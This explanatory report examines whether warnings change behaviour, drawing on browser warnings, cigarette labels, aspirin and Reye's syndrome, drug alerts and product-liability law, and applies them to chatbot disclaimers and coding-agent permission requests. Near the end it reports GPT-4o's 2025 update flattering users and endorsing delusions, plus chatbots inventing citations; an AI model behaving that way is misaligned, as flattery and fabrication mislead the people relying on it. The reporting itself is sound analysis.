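Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2014) separated some of these causes in *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning*. They showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, with its extra steps. About 56% clicked through, compared with 68% for Chrome's own warning. The researchers estimated that the design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap in click-through rates between the browsers. Adding a picture of a policeman or a criminal to Chrome's warning made almost no difference.

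Google then tried to make the warning easier to understand and harder to ignore. For *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote the text in plain language. They also made the safe choice a prominent blue button labelled "Back to safety" and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". The share of people who heeded the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points.

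Yet the researchers wrote that they had "ultimately failed" to produce a warning that people understood well. Many users still couldn't say what the threat was or which of their data was at risk. The researchers credited the improvement in behaviour to the design, which made one choice easy to find and the other slightly tiresome. The redesign changed behaviour far more than understanding, whereas the general security training improved knowledge much more than behaviour.

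Heeding a warning isn't always the right decision, though. If a blocked website was genuine, a user who clicked "Back to safety" missed the visit and gained no protection. Google could accept many such mistakes because a missed visit is usually a small inconvenience, while a stolen password can be a serious one. Click-through rates alone can't show whether people became better at telling dangerous sites from safe ones.

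### Pictures on cigarette packs

Smokers have long kept smoking despite knowing the risk. Brewer and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, tested whether a stronger warning would help. They randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to have one of two kinds of label on their cigarette packs for four weeks. One group got large pictures of the harm smoking does, on the front and back of the pack. The other got a text warning on the side, as American packs already had.

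During the four weeks, 40% of the smokers given picture warnings tried to quit, compared with 34% of those given text warnings. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group said they had not smoked for at least a week. The pictures therefore led about one more smoker in every 53 to quit for at least a week. This effect is small for an individual, but if it lasted, it could prevent many deaths in a country with tens of millions of smokers.

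The pictures prompted stronger emotions, more thought about the harms and more conversations about quitting, but did not clearly change how likely smokers thought they were to be harmed, so they did not work mainly by informing people. The trial compared one warning with another, in a country that had required health warnings on cigarettes since the 1960s, so it did not measure the total effect of telling people that smoking kills. The experiments on chatbot notices have the same limitation.

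### Permission requests from AI agents

The closest modern equivalent of a browser warning is a coding agent's permission request. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on the user's computer, and it may ask for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests.

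The 93% approval rate doesn't show whether people look at requests before approving them. Some people probably approve without looking, but a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 would do damage, and the user refuses 70. She may have refused all 10 dangerous requests or none of them. To find out, researchers would have to insert requests that a careful user ought to refuse and count how many people approved them.

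Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. This is consistent with the familiar pattern in which safe experience makes people less careful, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead, which may be a better use of their attention. It is unclear from these figures whether they caught more mistakes.

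### Which findings should apply to chatbots

The finding most likely to apply to chatbots is that people are less likely to follow a warning when doing so takes more effort. This effect appeared with goggles, gloves, doors, recalls and browsers, and in F-Secure's survey the most common reason for not checking a chatbot's answer was having no reliable source to check against. Having to open a library database in another window adds effort, as did keeping goggles 60 feet away from players. But unlike wearing goggles, checking an answer protects a user only if it finds the error. A link beside every claim could make checking almost effortless and still mislead the user, as happened to some doctors when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

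Habituation should apply to chatbot notices too, perhaps more strongly. Browser warnings interrupt people and have to be clicked, whereas a chatbot's notice stays in the same place and requires no action. Many users may never have paid it much attention to begin with. Changing the notice's appearance would probably get more users to look at it, but they would still learn nothing about the particular answer they were reading.

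ChatGPT's notice appears with right and wrong answers alike, and most answers to everyday questions are right. This is the biggest difference between a chatbot's notice and most of the warnings in this research. A browser warning appears when the browser has detected a possible problem, and an "out of order" sign hangs on the broken machine. A cigarette warning appears on every pack, but every pack is harmful, so a smoker who heeds it each time makes no mistake.

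Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot gives 100 answers and 5 are wrong. If the same notice appears with all 100, each answer still has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a user who checked answers at random would have to check about 80 to find four of the errors. If the chatbot instead flagged only 10 answers, including four of the wrong ones, she could find those four with 10 checks, assuming her checks always worked. Flagged answers would be wrong 40% of the time and the others about 1% of the time. But she might then stop checking the 90 unflagged answers, one of which is wrong.

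To a user, a notice that appears with every answer is a false alarm 95 times in 100. Weather forecasters also worry about false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which the psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn varied the number of false alarms to see how it affected people's trust in later warnings. Unlike a storm warning, a chatbot's notice isn't a prediction of a particular error, so a good answer doesn't prove it wrong. But a user who has seen it beside hundreds of good answers has no more reason to act on it the next time.

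With "Check important info", she can at least choose what to check by how much an error would matter, but she still has to guess how likely an error is. A targeted warning, such as one shown only with references, would help her guess. It would resemble the explicit label in Smith's experiment, which warned of a hazard in the task people were doing.

Google's success with browser warnings is harder to copy in a chatbot. Its designers could make "Back to safety" the easy choice because leaving the site was almost always acceptable. If a chatbot made it equally easy to reject every answer, its users would lose 95 good answers to avoid 5 errors. A chatbot's designers would need to make checking easy instead, and checking an answer takes more than the one click needed to leave a website.

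## Public safety alerts that did and did not change practice

During the 1980s, American parents and doctors largely stopped giving aspirin, once a common remedy for children's fevers, to children with flu or chickenpox after news reports linked it to a rare and often fatal disease. Campaigns also persuaded millions of parents to lay infants on their backs. But many warnings about prescription drugs changed little or had unintended effects.

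Because researchers can't arrange for only half a country to hear about a danger, they use natural experiments. They compare what people did before and after an event outside the researchers' control, such as a government warning, that happened on a known date.

Comparing prescribing before and after a warning can mislead. Suppose doctors wrote 1,000 prescriptions for a drug one January, 900 the next January, when a regulator issued a warning, and 800 a year later. The drop after the warning is the same size as the drop the year before, so it isn't evidence that the warning worked. An interrupted time series accounts for this by extending the earlier trend past the warning and measuring how far the later figures depart from it. According to *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, studies with stronger designs like this one tend to find smaller or more mixed effects.

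Extending the trend from before a warning doesn't isolate the warning's effect if something else changed at the same time. Researchers can then use a comparison group, such as people the warning didn't apply to or a country that issued the same warning in a different year.

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome damages the brain and liver, mostly in children who have just had flu or chickenpox. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) found that 31% of the patients whose outcome doctors reported had died. Between 1980 and 1982, three American studies linked the syndrome to aspirin. In these and later studies, summarized in the editorial *A catch in the Reye is awry*, about 95% of the children with Reye's had taken aspirin or a related drug during the earlier illness, compared with 48% to 70% of similar children who didn't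 develop it.

*Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use* (Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn, 1992) counted articles about the link between aspirin and Reye syndrome in magazines and four national newspapers. Coverage rose from almost no articles in 1979 and 1980 to over 30 in 1982, and peaked again in 1985. In June 1982 the US Surgeon General advised against giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox (CDC, *Surgeon General's Advisory on the Use of Salicylates and Reye Syndrome*).

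Aspirin makers fought the warnings. They financed a group of paediatricians that threatened lawsuits, and half a million government pamphlets meant for supermarkets stayed in a warehouse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't require a warning on the label until June 1986.

The table combines this timeline with case counts from the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC, 1987). The last three rows draw on the CDC's *Reye Syndrome Surveillance* reports for 1987 and 1988 and for 1989. Each year runs from December to November.

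| Year | Main type of flu | Reye's cases | Cases after chickenpox | Publicity and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | A(H3N2) | 236 | 69 | |
| 1979 | A(H1N1) | 389 | 113 | |
| 1980 | B | 555 | 103 | First CDC cautions |
| 1981 | A(H3N2) | 297 | 77 | |
| 1982 | B (little flu) | 213 | 45 | First peak in news, Surgeon General's advisory |
| 1983 | A(H3N2) | 198 | 28 | |
| 1984 | A(H1N1) and B | 204 | 26 | |
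| 1985 | A(H3N2) | 93 | 15 | Second peak in news, voluntary labels |
| 1986 | B | 101 | 5 | Labels compulsory from June |
| 1987 | A(H1N1) | 36 | 7 | |
| 1988 | A(H3N2) | 25 | 4 | |
| 1989 | B and A(H1N1) | 25 | 3 | |

Reye's syndrome cases fell by 83% between 1980 and 1985, before warning labels on aspirin became compulsory, but this overstates the effect of the publicity. More than half of the fall came in 1981, before newspapers had paid much attention to the link with aspirin. Influenza B, the main type in 1980, tended to bring more Reye's cases than A(H3N2), the main type in 1981. The 1981 count was higher than that of 1978, the previous A(H3N2) year. CDC's *National Reye Syndrome Surveillance* also partly attributed the low counts of 1982 and 1983 to the flu of those years.

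Comparing years with the same type of flu gives a fairer measure of the fall in Reye's syndrome. Among A(H3N2) years, cases fell by 69% between 1981 and 1985. Among years with a lot of influenza B, they fell from 555 in 1980 to 101 in 1986 and 25 in 1989. Cases that followed chickenpox fell by 81% between 1981 and 1985, which is even stronger evidence because flu played little part in them and chickenpox stayed about as common.

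The ages of the children affected also suggest that publicity caused the decline. CDC's *Reye Syndrome* report for 1984 found that the decline since 1981 had been confined to children under ten, whose parents usually decide what they take. Cases among older children and teenagers began to fall only in 1985, amid what CDC's report for that year described as widespread publicity about the danger to teenagers as well as younger children. It is not obvious why a change in the flu virus would have reduced cases among young children three years before it reduced them among teenagers.

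Soumerai and colleagues cite marketing data showing that aspirin prescriptions for children fell significantly between 1980 and 1985, while those for adults did not. In a 1985 survey of 1,155 parents, aspirin made up only 6% of the medicines they had given for chickenpox. Belay and colleagues note that reported cases of Reye's syndrome also fell in Britain and Ireland after warnings to parents began there in June 1986.

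Some doctors doubt that aspirin caused Reye's syndrome. *Aspirin and Reye syndrome* (2007) argues that the evidence doesn't establish this, that the viruses involved may have changed, and that doctors may have mistaken inherited metabolic disorders for Reye's, in which case better diagnosis could explain part of the decline. The dispute matters less for judging the publicity, because parents and doctors gave children less aspirin whether or not it was to blame.

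The labels came too late to explain most of the fall in Reye's cases. The FDA reported in November 1985 that 68% of the children's aspirin in shops had a new voluntary label, but most of that year's Reye's patients had entered hospital in January and February. Soumerai and colleagues think the labels helped to maintain the new habit of not giving children aspirin once newspaper coverage declined. This is plausible, though the case counts can't confirm it.

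### Why parents switched

Reye's syndrome was so rare that few parents can have seen a case. Even in 1980, CDC's rate works out at about one child in 114,000. Most parents who gave aspirin had therefore done so for years without trouble. They still changed their behaviour, unlike the people in Barron's button experiments who ignored a late warning because the risky button had always paid.

Parents most likely heeded the aspirin warning because switching was easy and no more expensive. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) was as cheap as aspirin and sold in the same shops, so they only had to pick up a different bottle. Even a tiny risk is worth avoiding if avoiding it takes no effort, by the reasoning in Herley's paper on security advice. Checking a chatbot's answers, by contrast, takes effort every time.

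Many parents also switched without knowing much. In the 1985 survey, 84% recognised the name of the disease, but only 53% knew not to give aspirin for flu or chickenpox. Over half said they would give a sick child only what their doctor recommended, and by 1986 about 91% of paediatricians had stopped recommending aspirin for children's fever or pain. Parents who had missed the news could therefore still get the right advice from their doctor.

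Newspapers gave clearer instructions than the government did. Official broadcasts in 1985 mentioned "a possible association with medicines containing salicylate or aspirin", partly because of legal pressure. A 1982 Washington Post headline read "Children With Chicken Pox, Flu Shouldn't Use Aspirin, U.S. Says", which readers could follow without opening the article. Stories about lawyers fined for fake citations report the punishment, often without explaining what readers should do differently.

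The industry's resistance may even have helped. Each delayed label or cancelled pamphlet gave reporters another story, and each story repeated the advice.

### Laying infants on their backs

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the sudden death of a baby under one that doctors can't explain after a full investigation. In the late 1980s, researchers identified sleeping face down as a major risk. Campaigns in the 1990s told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs. *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* reports that SIDS deaths fell by well over half in most countries, especially in the first few years after a national campaign began.

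In the United States, the rate of sudden infant death syndrome fell from about 1.4 to 1.5 deaths per 1,000 births in the 1980s to 0.5 to 0.6 in the 2000s, according to *Cardiac Ion Channelopathies and the Sudden Infant Death Syndrome*. A national survey recorded a sharp rise in back sleeping as deaths fell. In Ireland, the rate fell from 2.1 in the 1980s to 0.7 to 0.8 in the later 1990s, which *Knowledge Assessment of Correct Infant Sleep Practices and Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* equates to 70 to 80 fewer deaths a year.

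Sleeping position may not explain the whole fall in SIDS, because many campaigns also advised parents not to smoke, swaddle their babies or let them overheat. Doctors could also have started recording some deaths as suffocation instead of SIDS, which would lower the SIDS rate without preventing any deaths. But relabelling can't be the whole explanation, because other sleep-related deaths also declined sharply in the late 1990s, according to *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

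As with aspirin, some people did the right thing without knowing why. In a Japanese study of 4,319 parents, 96.7% avoided laying their babies face down, but only 81.4% knew that the position was a risk, so at least 15% avoided it for some other reason. They may have copied relatives or nurses, or Japanese parents may have preferred the back position anyway.

The campaigns also failed to change what many parents do. Ding and colleagues report that a fifth of American mothers still lay infants on their sides or stomachs, and that sleep-related deaths have fallen more slowly since the 1990s. About 3,500 American infants still die this way each year. In *Vital Signs*, Bombard, Kortsmit and colleagues (2018) list other dangers that parents can avoid, such as soft bedding and sharing a bed. The share of parents who lay infants on their backs varies widely between groups. *Infant Care Practices,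 Caregiver Awareness of Safe Sleep Advice and Barriers* found studies in which almost all parents used only the back position and an American study in which fewer than half did.

### What drug warnings did to prescribing

Publicity can look more reliable than it is because people remember the campaigns that worked. Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey (2012) reduced this problem by reviewing research on FDA warnings in general. Gaffney (2012) reports in *Study* that they found 49 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of safety alerts, letters to doctors and "black box" warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label.

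Some warnings had strong, immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012) describes the overall impact as "varied and unpredictable". Use of a drug fell particularly sharply after warnings about that specific drug, though how far doctors switched to similar drugs varied. This fits the aspirin case, in which the warning named one product and parents had an alternative available.

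When the FDA warned against a drug for one group of patients, use in that group often fell a lot. But *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary by the federal health agency AHRQ, notes that use also fell modestly among patients who weren't at risk. Even doctors, who are trained to distinguish between patients, applied some of these warnings too broadly.

The finding closest to the chatbot problem concerns drugs that doctors could keep prescribing if they monitored patients for harm, for example with blood tests. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* reports that the review found warnings often reduced a drug's use but increased monitoring only briefly. Monitoring a patient resembles checking an AI's answer, because both add work to every use of something that is usually fine. If doctors, who have training and legal duties,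 soon stopped the extra checks, a newspaper story is unlikely to make office workers check every answer for years.

The same source cites evidence that warnings affect new prescriptions but not existing ones. A doctor whose patient is doing well on a drug has a good reason not to change it. Chatbot users who have had months of good answers may reason the same way, while people who have never tried one stay away.

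This review can't give a general success rate for warnings, because researchers tend to study warnings that caused controversy and many of the studies used simple before-and-after comparisons.

### Antidepressants and the danger of overshooting

In 2003 and 2004, regulators warned, based on randomised trials, that antidepressants might make some young people suicidal. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* reports that suicidal thinking and behaviour were about twice as common among children and adolescents on antidepressants as among those on placebo, though none of the trials recorded a suicide. In 2004 the FDA issued a black box warning covering patients under 18, and in 2007 it extended the warning to those under 25 (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, 2020).

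The warning still allowed doctors to prescribe antidepressants. Because untreated depression is also dangerous, doctors had to decide which patients would benefit and watch them for signs of trouble. The aim was appropriate reliance on the drugs rather than less reliance across the board.

Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage*, analysed data from 11 American health plans as an interrupted time series. In the second year after the FDA warnings, antidepressant use was lower than projected from the earlier trend by 31% among adolescents, 24% among young adults and 14.5% among adults aged 30 to 64, whom the warnings did not cover.

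Meanwhile, poisonings with psychotropic drugs (those that act on the mind) rose 22% above the trend among adolescents and 34% among young adults. Lu and colleagues treated these poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts and suggested that the warnings and news coverage might have done harm by leaving depression untreated. Suicide deaths did not clearly change in any age group.

In a letter to the BMJ, which had published the study, Barber, Azrael and Miller strongly criticized the use of psychotropic drug poisonings as a measure of suicide attempts. Many people who attempt suicide take other drugs, such as ordinary painkillers, and some psychotropic poisonings are accidents. Poisonings could therefore rise without any rise in suicide attempts. Whitely and colleagues complain more broadly that opponents of the warning misleadingly cited several studies that only compared trends across whole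 populations. Such studies can't show whether the young people who harmed themselves were the ones who had gone without treatment.

The fall in use is therefore much better established than the harm. *Duty to Warn* defends the warning, arguing that doctors became more careful, as intended. It cites a study in which young people with newly diagnosed depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy, which may have been an improvement for those with mild depression. But prescription counts can't show whether doctors withheld drugs from the patients who needed them least. The drop among older adults is the clearest sign that doctors avoided the drugs indiscriminately, since the trials behind the warnings gave no reason to change older patients' treatment.

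*Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, a study of a similar warning in Japan, also mentions earlier research in which prescribing changed among patients the warnings didn't target.

The warnings' effect on antidepressant use also faded. *Duty to Warn* reports that use among the young returned to its earlier level within five years. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found temporary changes in the Netherlands and Britain around times of intense news coverage, mostly among children and young adults, while overall use of the main type of antidepressant doubled between 2000 and 2010. Publicity would therefore appear to have worked in a study of only the months after a wave of stories, but to have had no effect in a study of only the decade as a whole.

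As with antidepressants, FDA warnings about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, may have reduced its use too much. According to *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*, varenicline use fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. If the warnings led some patients to keep smoking, they may have caused deaths, but the study could not separate the FDA's influence from other changes.

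Shoppers can also overreact to a warning. Soumerai and colleagues mention that American sales of apples and apple juice fell sharply after publicity in 1989 about Alar, a chemical that some growers used on apples. Shoppers couldn't see which apples contained it, so the only simple way to avoid Alar was to avoid apples. Someone who reads that chatbots invent facts has a similar problem unless she is willing to check the answers.

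### Five features and how AI compares

Soumerai and colleagues attribute the success of the aspirin warnings to a simple message, an available alternative, and doctors and pharmacists who repeated the advice. The table scores the main cases above and AI hallucinations on these three features and two others. The scores are judgements, and the comparison is an inference from very few cases.

| Feature | Aspirin | Infant sleep | Antidepressants | AI hallucinations |
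|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy substitute | Yes, acetaminophen | Yes, another position | Partly, psychotherapy | Partly, a database for references, but nothing as quick for a whole draft |
| One simple action | Yes | Yes | No, doctors had to weigh each case | Partly, looking up a title, but not for most other errors |
| Identifiable group at risk | Yes, children with flu or chickenpox | Yes, infants | Yes, young patients | No, any user with almost any task |
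| Repetition by a trusted adviser | Yes, doctors and pharmacists | Yes, doctors and nurses | No, prominent psychiatrists disagreed | Rarely |
| Gatekeeper who can act for the user | Partly, since many parents asked a doctor but anyone could buy aspirin | No, not at home | Yes, the prescriber | Rarely |

AI hallucinations don't get a clear "yes" on any of the five questions. Lawyers are somewhat better placed than most users, because judges and bar associations repeat the advice to them and an invented case is easy to look up. A student planning an essay or a tenant writing to a landlord may have no adviser. In many offices, the trusted adviser is an employer who encourages people to use AI more. Existing gatekeepers, such as journal editors, have let most invented references through.

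The cases suggest that publicity has more effect when a gatekeeper controls access, but that the effect isn't necessarily limited to the people at risk. Patients need a prescription for antidepressants, so persuading doctors was enough to change what millions of people took, including people who weren't at risk. Parents changed how their babies slept without anyone enforcing it at home. An easy substitute and a simple action may therefore matter more than a gatekeeper if the aim is to change behaviour without much unintended harm.

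Advice from a trusted person seems to help when the action is hard. Soumerai and colleagues cite a Stanford project on heart disease, in which a media campaign did little to change long-term habits until the researchers added face-to-face counselling.

This comparison is weak evidence. Five present-or-absent features can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only three cases with known outcomes. The aspirin case can't test features that researchers chose partly to explain it. The table also leaves out how severe the danger is. A parent who fears for a child's life will take more trouble than an employee who fears an embarrassing memo, so publicity about AI errors might fail to change behaviour even if all five features were present.

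Invented citations suggest that no single feature of an alert is enough to change practice. Looking up a title is simple, and courts have publicized the need for it since 2023, yet fake references became more common in scientific papers. One difference from the aspirin warning is that parents replaced aspirin with something equally convenient, whereas looking up a reference is extra work. Advice to swap one source for another may therefore work better than advice to check. For example, a lawyer could take every citation from a legal database and use the chatbot only to improve the wording, and a student could search a library catalogue instead of asking a chatbot for sources.

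Some of Li's students similarly switched to web search for questions on current events. But finding sources by hand is slower, so following even a clear instruction to use the library would take students more effort than it took parents to act on the aspirin headlines.

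## Changing the tool instead of the user

A chatbot's developer can change the chatbot itself, whereas aspirin's makers couldn't make their product safe for children with flu, so parents had to switch to another drug. If ChatGPT stopped inventing citations, that would protect all its users, including those who have never heard of the problem.

### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

*Remove Child Before Washing* (Moore and Lewis, 2021) describes the order in which safety engineers deal with a hazard. The best solution is to design it out of the product. If that would ruin the product, the next best is to put a guard between the hazard and the user. Engineers should rely on a warning only when neither is possible. A circular saw needs a sharp blade, so manufacturers cover most of the blade with a guard, which protects users better than a sticker telling them to keep their hands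 away.

A chatbot that took every citation from a database of real cases would remove most of the hazard of invented citations. A program that looked up each citation before the user saw it would be a guard, and ChatGPT's notice is a warning. Unlike the other two measures, the notice depends on the user to doubt the faulty answer, check it and find the error.

American courts have used the same order to decide who pays for an injury. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a Texas Supreme Court case, Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he was fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned people never to do this. But Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he assumed that the rim was also 16 inches and the warning did not apply. He also ignored instructions to use a mounting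 machine and not to lean over the tyre, though his employer had no working machine.

Goodrich argued that a tyre could not be defective if it carried a clear warning and was safe for anyone who followed it. The court disagreed and upheld the family's compensation, relying on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Under comment l to that section, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The comment's reasons are that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or not motivated to follow them.

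The case also suggests that manufacturers can be as slow as users to act on a known failure. According to the family's expert, the tyre industry had reports of such accidents by 1972, and Goodrich's testing department knew of the danger by 1976. A competitor started using a stronger design in some of its tyres in 1977, but Goodrich waited until 1991.

Not every American court puts design before warnings. Moore and Lewis describe *Hickerson v. Yamaha*, in which a federal appeals court applied South Carolina law and held that adequate warnings on a jet ski defeated a claim about its design. They object that the court overlooked a decision by the state's highest court adopting the newer Restatement's test.

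These rules may also do little to help someone misled by a chatbot. The liability rule in the Texas case covers physical harm to people and property, whereas an invented citation usually costs people money. The alternative design must also keep the product useful, so a chatbot that avoided hallucinations by refusing every question would not qualify.

*Article 9* of the European Union's AI Act sets a similar order. Providers of high-risk AI systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then add controls for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give information, and sometimes training, to the organisations that use the system. But the high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants, so Article 9 doesn't apply when someone asks a chatbot for references.

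In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties and weakened a separate duty to educate users. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act had required companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to "take measures to support" AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The amendment took effect three days after its publication on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

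Legislators justified the change by arguing that a strict duty didn't suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones. The new duty is more realistic, since even 20 hours of training did not stop doctors from accepting ChatGPT's errors. But an employer could probably meet it with a course that changes nobody's behaviour.

### A correct page one click away

Courts can also hold a company responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, as British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal did in the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

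The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there, and that the airline wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal called the second argument "remarkable", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

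The ruling suggests that a company can't escape responsibility for a chatbot's wrong answer just by publishing the correct one elsewhere. Its implications for notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" are less clear, because Air Canada relied on the linked page and not on a warning about the chatbot. The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably trusted the answer, which a prominent warning might have made harder to establish. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Blanchard and colleagues still read the case, along with the sanctions on lawyers, as evidence that warning users about possible errors gives organisations only limited protection.

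If other courts follow the tribunal, companies will have a stronger reason to fix their chatbots. Air Canada could correct the bereavement answer for all its customers at once. Without that correction, each customer would have to open the link and notice the contradiction.

### When publicity changes the tool

When publicity persuades a company or a court to act, it can protect even users who never hear of the failure. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

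Users' approval had helped cause the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. It later added such tests and promised to block launches over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when users' ratings looked good.

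The public complaints probably hastened the withdrawal, although OpenAI was also monitoring early use and internal signals and might have acted anyway. The problem was unusually easy to fix because OpenAI still had the previous version. Invented citations cannot be fixed this way because every earlier version of ChatGPT sometimes invents them too. The withdrawal also did not end sycophancy, which the Cheng study found across 11 models.

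Still, the withdrawal reached all of ChatGPT's users within days, including those who enjoyed the flattery or hadn't noticed it. Teaching users to recognise flattery would have taken far longer and protected them less, since even the perfectly informed user in Chandra's model could be misled.

The effect of publicity on chatbots' answers about elections is less clear. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit group Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. For Microsoft's Copilot, the figure was one in four. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, but only repeating the test could show by how much.

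The States United Democracy Center, another non-profit group, did test chatbots again, and CyberScoop reports that by 2026 the error rates of both models it tested had dropped to zero in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Criticism may have prompted the improvement, or newer models may have been better anyway. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A voter who doesn't know the candidates is unlikely to notice that one is missing, even after checking what the chatbot did say. The center also reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

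Legal publishers made a less visible change after *Mata v. Avianca*. Judge Castel had attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library reports that the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first included the full text of the fake case and added links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an unsearchable image without links. They now put a notice on rulings that discuss invented citations and try to keep those citations from linking to anything. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that sanctioned a lawyer over AI-generated citations.

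Courts have mostly changed their rules instead of their filing systems. Florida's Supreme Court adopted its rule on certifying citations in May 2026, nearly three years after *Mata*. The certification reminds people to check their citations just before a mistake can do damage. It also reaches people without a lawyer, who may have missed the publicity. But lawyers in federal court already had to make a reasonable inquiry into the law, and a busy lawyer can sign another statement without checking the citations. The rule is too new to know whether it has reduced fake citations.

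### Links that people seldom open

Developers can also make answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested two common features of chatbot answers: explanations and links to sources. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They could open any links in the answer but were asked not to search the web.

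The last two columns of the table are calculated from Kim's results. The first gives people's accuracy in the experiment, and the second estimates what their accuracy would have been if Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted to its answers in the same way.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy | Accuracy if Theta were 90% right |
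|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and somewhat more likely to accept right ones. People agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones only when they saw sources. Without sources, the wrong answers were more persuasive because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

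The last column suggests that explanations could still be useful in a more accurate tool. When Theta is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it tends to raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot errors. Offering both features would give the highest accuracy. But a developer who offered only one, and measured only how many questions users got right, would choose explanations over sources. Users would then accept more of the wrong answers.

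Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People also spent longer on questions where they opened a link, an average of 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 minutes where they didn't.

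The experiment probably makes links look more helpful than they are in everyday use. Kim's links were all real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, whereas chatbots in everyday use sometimes link to pages that don't support their claims.

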